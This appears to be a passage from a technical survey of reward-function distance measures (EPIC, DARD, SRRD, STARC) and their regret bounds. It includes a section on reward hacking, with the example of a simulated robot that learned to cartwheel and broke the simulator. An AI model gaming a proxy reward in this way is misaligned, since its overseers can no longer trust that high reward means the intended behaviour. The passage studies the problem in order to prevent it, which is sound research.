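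People who hold the behavioural view can reply that in a fixed environment with a competent optimiser, only an objective's best policies affect the outcome. The agent goes to A, and its ranking of B and C never affects what it does. Skalse and colleagues likewise argue that a learned reward with the right optimal policies is enough if the purpose is to compute an optimal policy.

Agreement on the best policies is a modest requirement, which also makes it easier to meet. Skalse and colleagues find that, in a fixed environment, almost all the kinds of data they study contain enough information to compute an optimal policy. The exception is a set of error-free comparisons that reveal only which course of events is better. In the car example, a person may rank arriving above staying and staying above crashing. Driving has an expected return of 4 if a crash is worth −50, but −1 if a crash is worth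 −100. The best policy therefore differs between the two cases, even though the ranking is the same.

The reply is correct only if the environment stays fixed and the optimiser is competent. If A becomes unavailable, an agent optimising the proxy goes to C instead of B. Skalse and colleagues also note that reinforcement learning algorithms often aren't guaranteed to find the best policy, so they suggest that preserving the whole policy ordering may be prudent. For example, an agent that ends up with its second choice one time in ten gets an average true reward of 0.96 if it optimises the true reward, where the second choice is B, and 0.9 if it optimises the proxy, where it is C.

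Weak optimisation can also make a bad proxy harmless. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy gradient training, which gradually raises the probability of outputs that score well. If the proxy is wrong only about outputs that are very improbable at the start, the policy stays close throughout training to the one the true reward would have produced. Suppose a proxy gives its highest score to a gibberish string that a language model almost never writes. The proxy's optimal policy writes only that string and so has enormous regret, but an ordinary training run may never sample the string. Agreement on the best policies is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result from a real training run.

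## Equivalence in every environment

A proxy and the true reward may have the same best policies in one environment but not in another. A stricter notion of equivalence requires them to have the same best policies in every environment, for any transition function and starting state. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding potential shaping always meets this requirement. A distance based on this notion should be unaffected by these two changes but sensitive to other differences.

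### Why potential shaping is harmless

Designers use shaping to speed up learning, for example by paying a robot for progress towards a goal as well as for reaching it. Over the first T steps of any course of events, the added terms sum to

Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because each step adds γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) and the next step subtracts it, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent starts, so shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

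In the car example with γ = 0.9, suppose Φ is −10 for the arrived state and 0 for the others. Shaping then reduces the reward for a safe arrival by 9, but adds −9 + 10 = 1 for every further step the car remains in the arrived state. Discounted back to the start, these additions sum to 9 and cancel the reduction. If the episode ended on arrival, the additions would not occur, so driving would be worth 4 − 0.9 × 9 = −4.1 and staying parked would become the best policy. In tasks that end, Φ therefore has to take the same value in every final state.

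Ng, Harada and Russell proved a converse in 1999, which Gleave and colleagues restate. For any added term that is not potential shaping, there is some reward and some transition function for which no policy that is best with the term is best without it. For example, suppose the added term depends on the action and gives a bonus of 1 for driving. If driving and staying lead to the same state, and the original reward gives 0.5 more for staying, the bonus changes the best action from staying to driving. Potential shaping cannot cause this reversal, because Φ depends only on the states.

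The converse concerns terms that are safe to add to any reward whatsoever. A particular reward can tolerate other changes, and doubling it is one. Gleave and colleagues combine scaling and shaping in one definition, and call R̂ equivalent to R if

R̂(s, a, s′) = λR(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some λ > 0 and some bounded Φ. Adding a constant c to every step is also allowed, since it is shaping with Φ = c/(γ − 1) in every state.

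### Building the EPIC distance

The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, removes shaping first and scale second. The first stage is canonicalisation, which replaces each reward by one standard member of its class of equivalent rewards:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are independent draws from the same distribution over states, and A is a draw from a distribution over actions. The evaluator chooses both distributions, and neither depends on the environment's transition function.

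The formula is easier to read with m(s) for the average reward of a step that starts in s, takes a random action and ends in a random state. It then becomes

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γE[m(S)]

The standard member is thus itself a shaped version of R, with m as the potential, minus a constant.

Shaping R with any Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward R(s, a, s′). It also adds −Φ(s) plus a constant to the average m(s), so γm(s′) − m(s) gains −γΦ(s′) + Φ(s) plus a constant, which cancels the Φ(s) and Φ(s′) terms added to R. The last term removes the remaining constants because S and S′ have the same distribution.

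For example, suppose one reward gives an agent g(s′) for entering a state and another gives it g(s) for leaving a state. The first canonicalises to g(s′) minus the average of g, and the second to γ times that difference. The two rewards differ on almost every step, but their canonical forms differ only in scale.

To remove scale, EPIC uses the Pearson correlation ρ, which does not change when one multiplies either quantity by a positive number or adds a constant. The distance is

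D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between C(R) and C(R̂) over a coverage distribution of steps. D is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. In the car example, EPIC puts the tenfold copy of the reward at distance 0 and the shrunken negative at distance 1, so it avoids the mistake that subtraction made.

The reward for outcomes A, B and C depends only on the outcome reached, so canonicalisation just subtracts a constant. With equal weight on the three outcomes, the correlation between true and proxy values is 0.29 and the distance is about 0.60. If the coverage distribution puts 98% of its weight on A and 1% on each of the others, the distance falls to 0.40.

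The earlier proxy with values 0.9, 1 and 0 has a regret of 0.4, whereas the test case has none. With equal weights, however, the earlier proxy's EPIC distance is only 0.25, which is smaller than the test case's. This order makes sense if outcomes can become unavailable, because the test case loses 0.6 when A disappears, while the earlier proxy never loses more than 0.4, whichever outcomes remain.

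### The regret bound

Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent which follows the proxy's best policy instead of the true reward's best policy has a regret of at most

16K‖R‖₂D/(1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖₂ is the root mean square of the true reward, and K measures how well the coverage distribution represents what the agent will do. K must be large enough that, at every point in time, neither of the two best policies takes any step with more than K times its probability in the coverage distribution. For example, if a step has a probability of 0.001 in the coverage distribution and the proxy's best policy takes it half the time, K is at least 500. If the coverage distribution omits a step that one of these policies takes, no K is large enough and there is no guarantee.

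The 16 is the product of 2, 2 and 4. The first 2 arises as in the 2ε argument. The second comes from the definition of D, which halves the distance between the canonical rewards after scaling both to the same size. The 4 arises because canonicalisation combines four reward terms and can make a reward up to four times as large.

The bound holds even for unseen transition functions, provided the coverage is broad enough, and it goes to zero as D does. But it is very loose. In the test case, K is 3 and ‖R‖₂ is about 0.67, so the bound for a single step is 19, although no policy can lose more than 1. The bound would rule out even the worst policy only if D were below about 0.031, which means a correlation above 0.998.

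Larger environments make this worse. With uniform coverage, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 on a 10-by-10 grid with four moves. At γ = 0.99, the bound becomes 64 million times ‖R‖₂D. Gleave and colleagues advise covering plausible steps broadly and leaving out impossible ones, which lowers K. But their proof relies on drawing state, action and next state independently, which usually produces some impossible steps, so it does not fully support the advice.

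For continuous spaces, their version of the theorem also requires rewards that change gradually between similar steps. Without this condition, a proxy could be wrong at exactly the points an optimal policy visits, which might be too few to affect an average.

There is no matching lower bound, because D can be large even when regret is zero, as in an environment where actions make no difference. Skalse and colleagues later proved that neither EPIC nor its successor DARD gives tight guarantees on worst-case regret.

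### The 2020 experiments

The paper that introduced EPIC includes tests on small simulated tasks. On the grid without slipping, Path and Cliff, the two rewards from the earlier cliff example, have the same best policy but an EPIC distance of 0.27. Sparse and Dense, another pair on the same grid, look very different but are equivalent, and their distance is 0.

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two baselines of their own. The first correlates the returns of whole episodes, and it can go wrong when episodes begin in different states. The second, Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC), takes all the rewards equivalent to one candidate, finds the one closest to the other candidate, and divides that distance by the distance an all-zero reward would have. NPEC ignores shaping and scale, but it isn't always symmetric. In a two-state example without discounting, the distance is 0.5 in one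 direction and 1 in the other.

The search is also hard to carry out. On a task where an agent accelerates left or right along a line, NPEC gave two equivalent rewards a distance of 0.58, while EPIC gave them less than 0.001. For 25 comparisons on this task, a quick version of EPIC took 17 seconds and NPEC took more than eight hours. Comparing the rewards by training policies would have taken about four hours.

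The main test used PointMaze, in which an agent has to move around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards in a training maze and measured their distance from the true reward. They then trained new agents on each reward, both in that maze and in a test maze with the wall in a different place. An agent that had learned its route in the training maze would run into the new wall.

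They used three coverage distributions, which came from an agent acting at random, an expert, and an agent that switched between the two. The returns below are true returns, so values closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
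| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance from the true reward went with a good return in both mazes, and the distance ranked them in the same order under all three coverage distributions. NPEC was much more sensitive to coverage. Under random coverage, the NPEC distance from the true reward was 96 times as large for the states-only adversarial reward as for the preference reward. Under expert coverage, it was only twice as large.

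The results separate good rewards from bad ones, but they don't support finer distinctions. In the test maze, agents trained on the preference reward did better than agents trained on the true reward, even though the true reward is at distance zero by definition.

Mirage is a reward that Gleave and colleagues designed to make these measures fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near a distant spot on the other side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. A random agent seldom gets there, and an expert has no reason to go. Under expert coverage, Mirage looks closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards do, yet agents trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward.

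This failure is consistent with the regret bound. An agent that optimises Mirage has an incentive to spend its time near the spot that the expert avoids, so K is enormous or does not exist. The mixture covers more of the maze, because the expert's moves take the agent around the wall and the random moves take it away from the goal. Under the mixture, Mirage is at distance 0.397. But the evaluators could tell that this coverage was broad enough because they knew where the error was. Someone testing an unfamiliar proxy doesn't know which rare situation to include.

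Coverage can also be too narrow to reveal ordinary errors. When Gleave and colleagues confined the agent to a tiny square that excluded the goal, the regression reward had a distance of 0.705. The adversarial reward had a smaller distance, 0.558, even though it had produced the worst policy of all the learned rewards. Mirage had a distance close to zero.

### Learned rewards on impossible steps

The average m(s) used in canonicalisation pairs a state with every other state, including those the agent could never reach in one move. On the 10-by-10 grid with four moves, at most 400 of the 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state can occur. A hand-written formula may give sensible values for the rest, but a learned reward is trained only on possible steps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned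 reward for that step is likely to be wrong, and EPIC includes it in the average.

The paper's alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), needs a model of the environment's transition function. It changes the canonicalisation to

C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. Φ still cancels, and the Pearson distance is computed as before. The last term may still use the reward for a step from S′ to S″ that cannot happen, but both states are close to the original step, so that reward is less likely to be very inaccurate.

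EPIC's canonical reward has the same best policies as the original because it is a shaped version of it. DARD's may not, because its last term depends on s and s′ jointly and in general is not a difference of potentials. The paper proves that DARD is a pseudometric that is unaffected by shaping, but does not prove a regret bound.

The experiments used two tasks. In Bouncing Balls an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher a robot arm has to touch a target. These are the results with random coverage, where higher returns are better:

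| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped true reward, with noise on impossible steps | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Regression, including impossible steps | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
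| Preference comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The two regression rewards show that EPIC's distance depends on whether a reward has learned from impossible steps. Both rewards trained good policies, but in Bouncing Balls the EPIC distance was 0.690 for the ordinary one and 0.014 for the one that had also learned from impossible steps. In Reacher, EPIC placed the preference reward closer to the true reward than ordinary regression, although its policies earned a return of 33, compared with 82 for regression. DARD ordered the two correctly, but its distances of 0.050 for regression and 0.064 for the preference reward give little indication of such a large difference in return.

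The Bouncing Balls test favoured DARD somewhat, because the researchers chose input features that would make learned rewards unreliable on impossible steps. EPIC's large distances are also partly justified, because if the dynamics changed so that an impossible step became possible, an agent would act on the arbitrary value that its reward gives to that step. The noisy reward in the table is harmless only while the environment stays the same. DARD lacks the guarantee for every environment, but it provides a usable comparison in environments much like the current one.

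DARD has trouble when neighbouring steps have almost the same reward, because small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison. In PointMaze under random coverage, it gave a regression reward a distance of 0.195, compared with EPIC's 0.015. When the researchers made each time step five times as long, so that neighbouring steps differed more, the distances fell to 0.016 and 0.006. (In the original maze, this reward did train a worse policy than the true reward, with a return of −8.0 against −4.7, so some distance was justified.)

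The transition model can also introduce errors. These can make DARD miss a difference between two rewards, but they cannot make it separate two fully equivalent ones. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* considers a driving model trained on data with so few collisions that it never predicts one. Two rewards that differ only on collisions may then look the same, unless the comparison data contain some collisions. For the parked car, this would hide the difference between a reward that penalises crashes and one that ignores them.

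### Comparing rewards with missing data

An evaluator may have a log of steps with their rewards but no function to query for the possible steps missing from it. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that the usual way of estimating EPIC fails in this case. It divides a sum of rewards by the number of steps there would be if none were missing, so every missing step counts as a reward of zero.

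They illustrate this with eight states and rewards that consist of a constant plus random shaping. A correct canonicalisation maps all of these rewards to the same value. With complete data, EPIC's estimate for one step was the same in all 1,000 simulations. The estimate's standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the steps missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) combines features of EPIC and DARD. Its canonicalisation has eight terms:

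C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ is the set of non-final states that follow s′, and S₂ is the set of non-final states that follow s. S₃ contains the starting states of all the steps in the data, and S₄ contains the states that follow those in S₃. S₅ contains the states that follow those in S₁, and S₆ contains the states that follow those in S₂.

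The first four terms compare the neighbourhood of the step, which DARD uses, with the whole dataset, which EPIC uses. By themselves they leave some shaping behind, the average of γ²Φ(S₁) − γ²Φ(S₄) + γΦ(S₃) − γΦ(S₂), which the other four terms cancel. Only the last two terms require steps between states that may not be connected. Their sets overlap with those in earlier terms, so the data will usually contain at least some of these steps.

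The regret bound has the same form as EPIC's, but its constant is 32 instead of 16 because the canonicalisation has eight terms instead of four. The proof also assumes that S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution.

Nyanhongo and colleagues argue for SRRD's robustness with a theorem about the shaping that remains when steps are missing. Let M be the largest absolute value of Φ and Z the largest absolute reward. The remaining shaping, relative to an upper limit on the size of the canonical reward, is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. This comparison is weaker than it looks because, in the worst case, the proof allows 2M of remaining shaping for all three. The ratios differ because the proof divides by Z times the number of terms that remain, which is two for EPIC, three for DARD and six for SRRD. They acknowledge that the actual order of performance may differ.

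The experiments are better evidence. Nyanhongo and colleagues sampled two equivalent rewards on a 20-by-20 grid and in a version of Bouncing Balls, so the correct distance was always 0. SRRD's average distance over 200 trials came close to 0 with less data than DARD or EPIC needed. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the data never covered more than a tenth of all combinations, however long the agent explored. EPIC then did hardly better than a Pearson distance without canonicalisation.

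In another test, the researchers computed rewards from the behaviour of different agents and used each distance to identify which agent a new reward belonged to. They combined seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, with four ways of obtaining rewards. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24, though many of the margins were small. On grid rewards that the researchers had shaped themselves, SRRD identified the right agent 75.8% of the time and EPIC 69.3%. On grid rewards learned by an adversarial method, SRRD scored 86.2%, EPIC 84.9% and a plain Pearson distance 82.3%. The test did not measure how well the distances predict how much true reward a proxy would lose, which is a different task from recognising an agent.

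These canonicalisations all remove only potential shaping, but rewards learned from data can differ in other ways. Nyanhongo and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the shaped rewards on the grid. With noise up to the size of the largest reward, SRRD still led, but by a smaller margin. With noise up to five times that size, SRRD, DARD and EPIC all performed about the same as the plain Pearson distance. Noise that large can easily change which policies are best, so a large distance is no longer a mistake, although the paper describes the measures as ineffective at this level. The test suggests that canonicalisation is worth the effort only when shaping accounts for much of the difference between two rewards. Nyanhongo and colleagues similarly suggest that SRRD's margins are narrower on learned rewards because those rewards may differ by more than potential shaping.

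## Agreement on the ranking of all policies in one environment

Another way to measure the distance between two rewards is to fix one environment and compare how they rank all the policies in it, including the bad ones. This can use what people know about the agent's environment, unlike a measure that has to work in every environment. Including all the policies also takes into account how the agent behaves before it finds the best ones, which is ignored if only the best policies are compared.

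Bad policies matter because training passes through them and may stop at one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) point out that optimising such a policy further can change behaviour abruptly. They mention a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel and scored so far above earlier policies that it broke the simulator. They therefore assume nothing about which policies an agent will pass through, and ask whether any change in policy could raise the proxy return while lowering the true return.

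In the test case with outcomes A, B and C, an agent that has not yet discovered A may start by choosing B. Switching to C is such a change, because it raises the agent's proxy return from 0 to 0.6 and lowers its true return from 0.6 to 0.

### When two rewards rank every policy the same way

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards have the same policy ordering in an environment if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and next-state redistribution. EPIC already ignores shaping and scaling. Next-state redistribution changes how the reward for an action depends on the state it leads to, but keeps the average for each state and action:

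E[R̂(s, a, S′)] = E[R(s, a, S′)]

Here S′ is the next state, drawn from the transition function. Steps that cannot happen may have any reward, because they don't contribute to the average.

In the car example, arriving earns 10 and crashing earns −50, so driving earns 4 on average. A reward of 0 for arriving and 40 for crashing has the same average, because 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 40 = 4. The agent can only choose whether to drive, not how the drive ends, so the two rewards rank every policy in the same way. The distance between them in this environment should therefore be zero, even though one penalises crashes and the other rewards them. On the icy road, where one trip in five ends in a crash, driving earns −2 under the original reward and 8 under the other, so they no longer rank the policies in the same way.

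### Why exact agreement is too strict

One might hope that a proxy could leave out some distinctions and still never point in the wrong direction. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J(π) < J(π′) and Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π′)

Two reward functions are unhackable if there is no pair of policies that they rank in opposite orders. An unhackable proxy may still give two policies equal value when one is better under the true reward.

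Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives cleaning the attic a higher value than cleaning both other rooms. Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in value depends on how large they are. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives the attic and bedroom together a higher value than the kitchen.

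The safe proxies stop being safe once the robot can randomise. One of them counts the attic and the bedroom. Under this proxy, a robot that always cleans just the kitchen gets a return of 0, while one that cleans just the attic one day in ten and otherwise does nothing gets 0.1. Their true returns are 1 and 0.1, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that in every environment, if a set of policies contains an open set (roughly, some policy together with all small variations of its action probabilities), then two unhackable rewards either rank the policies in the set the same way, or at least one of them gives every policy in the set the same return. Restricting attention to good policies doesn't avoid this result, because the theorem covers the set of all policies within some ε of the best proxy return. It also covers the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

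The proof is short if the agent can flip a coin at the start and remember the result. Two unhackable rewards share a best policy and a worst policy. Suppose the agent follows the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Both returns then rise steadily with λ. Any other policy π has the same true return as the mixture with λ = α, for some α, and the same proxy return as the mixture with λ = β, for some β. If α and β differ, a mixture with λ between them is better than π under one reward and worse under the other, which makes the rewards hackable. So α = β for every policy, and the two rankings are identical.

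For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues state that every reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, provided that at least two of the policies are distinguishable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state, with discounting) do not all lie on one line. The simplest exception is a set of two policies, where a non-constant proxy is equivalent to the reward if it ranks them in the same order and hackable if it ranks them in the opposite order.

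A claim of unhackability therefore means little unless it specifies the set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that its repaired proxy is unhackable relative to two policies, the proxy's own optimal policy and a reference policy. This guarantees that the proxy's optimal policy does at least as well as the reference policy on the true reward. The guarantee is useful, but it doesn't cover the policies in between.

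*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the impossibility result to agents that have the right reward but the wrong model of the environment. On large sets of policies, if two transition functions give different rankings and neither ranks all policies equally, they rank some pair of policies in opposite ways. When the model is wrong, even restricting the policies to a finite set does not avoid this in general. Anyone who compares rewards using an estimated transition function can run into the same problem.

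*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition of unhackability "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues themselves call it "arguably too strict". One reason is that the definition treats all policies as equally likely to come up. A policy with a low proxy return and a very high true return makes the two objectives hackable, but an agent is unlikely to find it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which won't solve climate change in the process. They suggest an approximate version that ignores a misranked pair of policies if their true returns differ by less than some ε.

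### Worst-case regret

The approximate version leads to a matter of degree, which is the largest true loss on any misranked pair. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues express this loss as a share of the range of true returns, and also count pairs on which the proxy is indifferent. The worst-case regret is the maximum of

[J(π₁) − J(π₂)] / [max J − min J]

over all pairs of policies with Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁). A value of 0.1 means that no change of policy that the proxy permits can cost more than a tenth of what is at stake.

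In the test case, the true values of A, B and C are 1, 0.6 and 0, and the proxy values are 1, 0 and 0.6. Always choosing C has a proxy return of 0.6, and so does choosing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. The true return of this mixture is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, while always choosing C has a true return of 0. The range of true returns is 1, so the worst-case regret is 0.84. If the mixture were 59% A and 41% B, switching to C would raise the proxy return from 0.59 to 0.6.

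### Building a STARC metric

Computing worst-case regret directly requires searching over pairs of policies. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics instead compare the rewards in three steps.

The first step is canonicalisation, as in EPIC, but it has to remove next-state redistribution as well as shaping. One formula that does this is Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)]

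S′ again follows the transition function, and V^π(s) is the expected return from s under a policy π. This can be any fixed policy, such as one that acts at random, as long as it is the same for both rewards. Averaging over S′ removes the effect of next-state redistribution. Shaping adds γΦ(S′) − Φ(s) to the reward and lowers V^π(s) by Φ(s), so the two changes cancel.

The result is how much an agent gains by taking action a now and then following π, compared with following π from the start. If the parked car drives half the time, its expected return is 2, and VAL gives +2 for driving and −2 for staying. VAL gives the same two numbers for the reward that assigns 40 to a crash.

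Another option is to choose the reward with the smallest L2 norm (L2 distance from the all-zero reward) among all rewards that differ only by shaping and redistribution. This gives tighter regret bounds, but Skalse and colleagues found that it took too much computation in their experiments.

The second step removes scale by dividing the canonical reward by its size. The size can be the L2 norm, another norm, or the difference between the highest and lowest expected return. If every policy has the same return, the canonical reward is zero everywhere, and this step leaves it unchanged.

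The third step is to measure the distance between the two standardised rewards, again using any norm or a measure that stays within constant factors of a norm, such as the angle between the rewards.

For the three outcomes, VAL with a random policy subtracts the average value. The true reward becomes 0.47, 0.07 and −0.53, and the proxy becomes 0.47, −0.53 and 0.07. With the L2 norm in both remaining steps, the distance is 1.19 on a scale from 0 to 2. Several other proxies for the same true reward make useful comparisons:

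| Proxy values of A, B, C | Largest regret of a best policy | Worst-case regret | STARC distance (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.2, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 1, 0, 0.6 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.19 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1, −0.6, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The proxy that swaps A and B has the wrong best policy, but it is closer to the true objective than the two proxies that get A right and get B and C wrong. The outcomes it swaps are both good, so acting on it never loses much value.

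A smaller distance doesn't always mean lower worst-case regret. The constant proxy is at distance 1 and the test case is at 1.19, but the constant proxy has higher worst-case regret.

### The angle between two rewards

The reason this works is that expected return is linear in how often each step occurs. For a policy π, write

η^π(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s′)

The quantity η^π(s, a, s′) is the expected number of times an agent following policy π takes action a in state s and moves to state s′, with later occurrences discounted. The expected return is the sum of η^π(s, a, s′) R(s, a, s′) over all such steps, where R is the reward function. η^π depends only on the policy and the environment.

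Each policy is thus a point, and together the points form a solid shape with flat sides. With three outcomes, the shape is a triangle with corners A, B and C. A reward defines a slope across the triangle, so policies with equal returns lie on parallel contour lines. The proxy's contour line through C crosses the side between A and B at the point for 60% A and 40% B, the mixture behind the worst-case regret of 0.84.

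If two rewards increase fastest in the same direction, their contour lines coincide and they rank all policies alike. The larger the angle between their directions, the more true value an agent can lose while moving along a contour line of the proxy. In the test case, this angle is about 73 degrees. Skalse and colleagues show that every STARC metric stays within constant factors of the angle. Others have used the angle to decide when to stop optimising a proxy.

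The same picture explains the ordering theorem. With 32 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 numbers, but the points for all policies vary in only 32 × 3 = 96 independent directions. Changes to the reward in the other 4,000 directions shift every policy's return by the same amount, and these are exactly the changes that shaping and next-state redistribution can produce. Within the 96 directions, only multiplying the reward by a positive constant preserves the ranking.

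### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues set two requirements for a pseudometric d. It is sound if there is a constant U such that, for any two rewards and any policies with Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁),

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d(R, R̂)

It is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁) has

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≥ L · (max J − min J) · d(R, R̂)

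and if two rewards that are both constant across policies are at distance zero. Soundness means that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case regret. Completeness means that a large distance is never a false alarm, because some change of policy really is costly.

All STARC metrics meet both requirements. The soundness proof applies the 2ε argument to the standardised rewards. The completeness proof places a small ball inside the shape formed by all policies, then picks two opposite points on the ball that the proxy rates as equal. The true loss between them grows with the ball's diameter and with the angle between the rewards.

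Writing w for the worst-case regret, the two requirements together give

L · d ≤ w ≤ U · d

whenever the true reward is not constant. From this it follows that any two pseudometrics that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors. If d₁ has the constants L₁ and U₁, and d₂ has L₂ and U₂, then L₁d₁ ≤ w ≤ U₂d₂, so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. The same argument works in the other direction. In a 2025 summary of the work, Joar Skalse concludes that nobody can improve on STARC metrics without giving up some of their desirable properties.

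### Why the constants matter

The theorems prove that U and L exist but don't bound how far apart they are. For a single choice among three outcomes, with VAL, a random policy and the L2 norm, the best values are L = 0.5 and U ≈ 1.15. The distance of 1.19 in the test case then implies that the worst-case regret is at least 0.60. The upper bound is 1.38, which is too high to exclude any possible regret value.

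In some other environments, the L2 distance is a much worse guide to the worst-case regret. Suppose a car starts on an icy road one morning in a thousand and on a dry road otherwise, and on each road it can drive or stay. Driving is better by 1 on the dry road, and staying is better by 1 on the ice. The proxy matches this reward on the dry road and reverses it on the ice. The two canonical rewards are then at right angles, so the L2 distance is 1.41, but the worst-case regret is only 0.002 because ice is so rare.

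Now suppose driving on the dry road is better by only 0.01, and the proxy is right about the ice but wrong about the dry road. The canonical rewards are almost identical, with a distance of 0.02. But the dry road comes up so often that this small error outweighs what happens on the ice. The proxy therefore rates the worst policy above the best one, and the worst-case regret is 1.

So in one environment, with one metric, the ratio of worst-case regret to distance varies by a factor of more than 35,000. This is consistent with the theorem because L can be tiny and U large. Another STARC metric, which multiplies each entry of the canonical reward by the probability of starting on that road before taking the L2 norm, does much better here, giving distances of 0.002 and 1.99. The two metrics are equivalent up to constant factors, but a designer who used the unweighted one to choose a proxy could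 choose very badly.

### What EPIC and DARD get wrong

EPIC's regret bound measures the loss in true reward relative to the size of the true reward, ‖R‖₂. Skalse and colleagues argue that the loss should instead be measured as a share of what the agent could gain or lose. ‖R‖₂ can be enormous even when that range is tiny. Suppose two rewards disagree completely about everything a home robot can do, but assign the same very large rewards to various kinds of teleporting, which it can't do. The teleporting rewards dominate the correlation, so the EPIC distance is close to 0, although a robot that optimizes the wrong reward does as badly as possible on the true one. EPIC's bound is still correct, but ‖R‖₂ is so large that the bound gives no useful information.

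Gleave and colleagues could reply that EPIC is meant to cover every environment, including one where robots can teleport, but the other criticism would still apply. Suppose an agent can earn reward only by pressing a button in one state. Under one reward it gets 1 if a light turns red and 0.1 if the light turns green, and under the other these values are swapped. Whatever the odds of red and green, both rewards rank policies by how often they press the button. The rankings therefore agree in every environment, yet the EPIC distance is positive because the rewards differ by more than shaping and scaling. Together, the two criticisms show that EPIC is neither sound nor complete.

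DARD uses the transition function, but it doesn't remove next-state redistribution, and applying its canonicalisation twice can give a different result from applying it once. Skalse and colleagues also construct an environment with three states that the agent visits in a fixed cycle, whatever it does. They compare two rewards that are zero on every possible step and differ only on impossible steps. Every policy therefore has the same return under both rewards, but DARD gives them a positive distance.

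### The test of 223 measures

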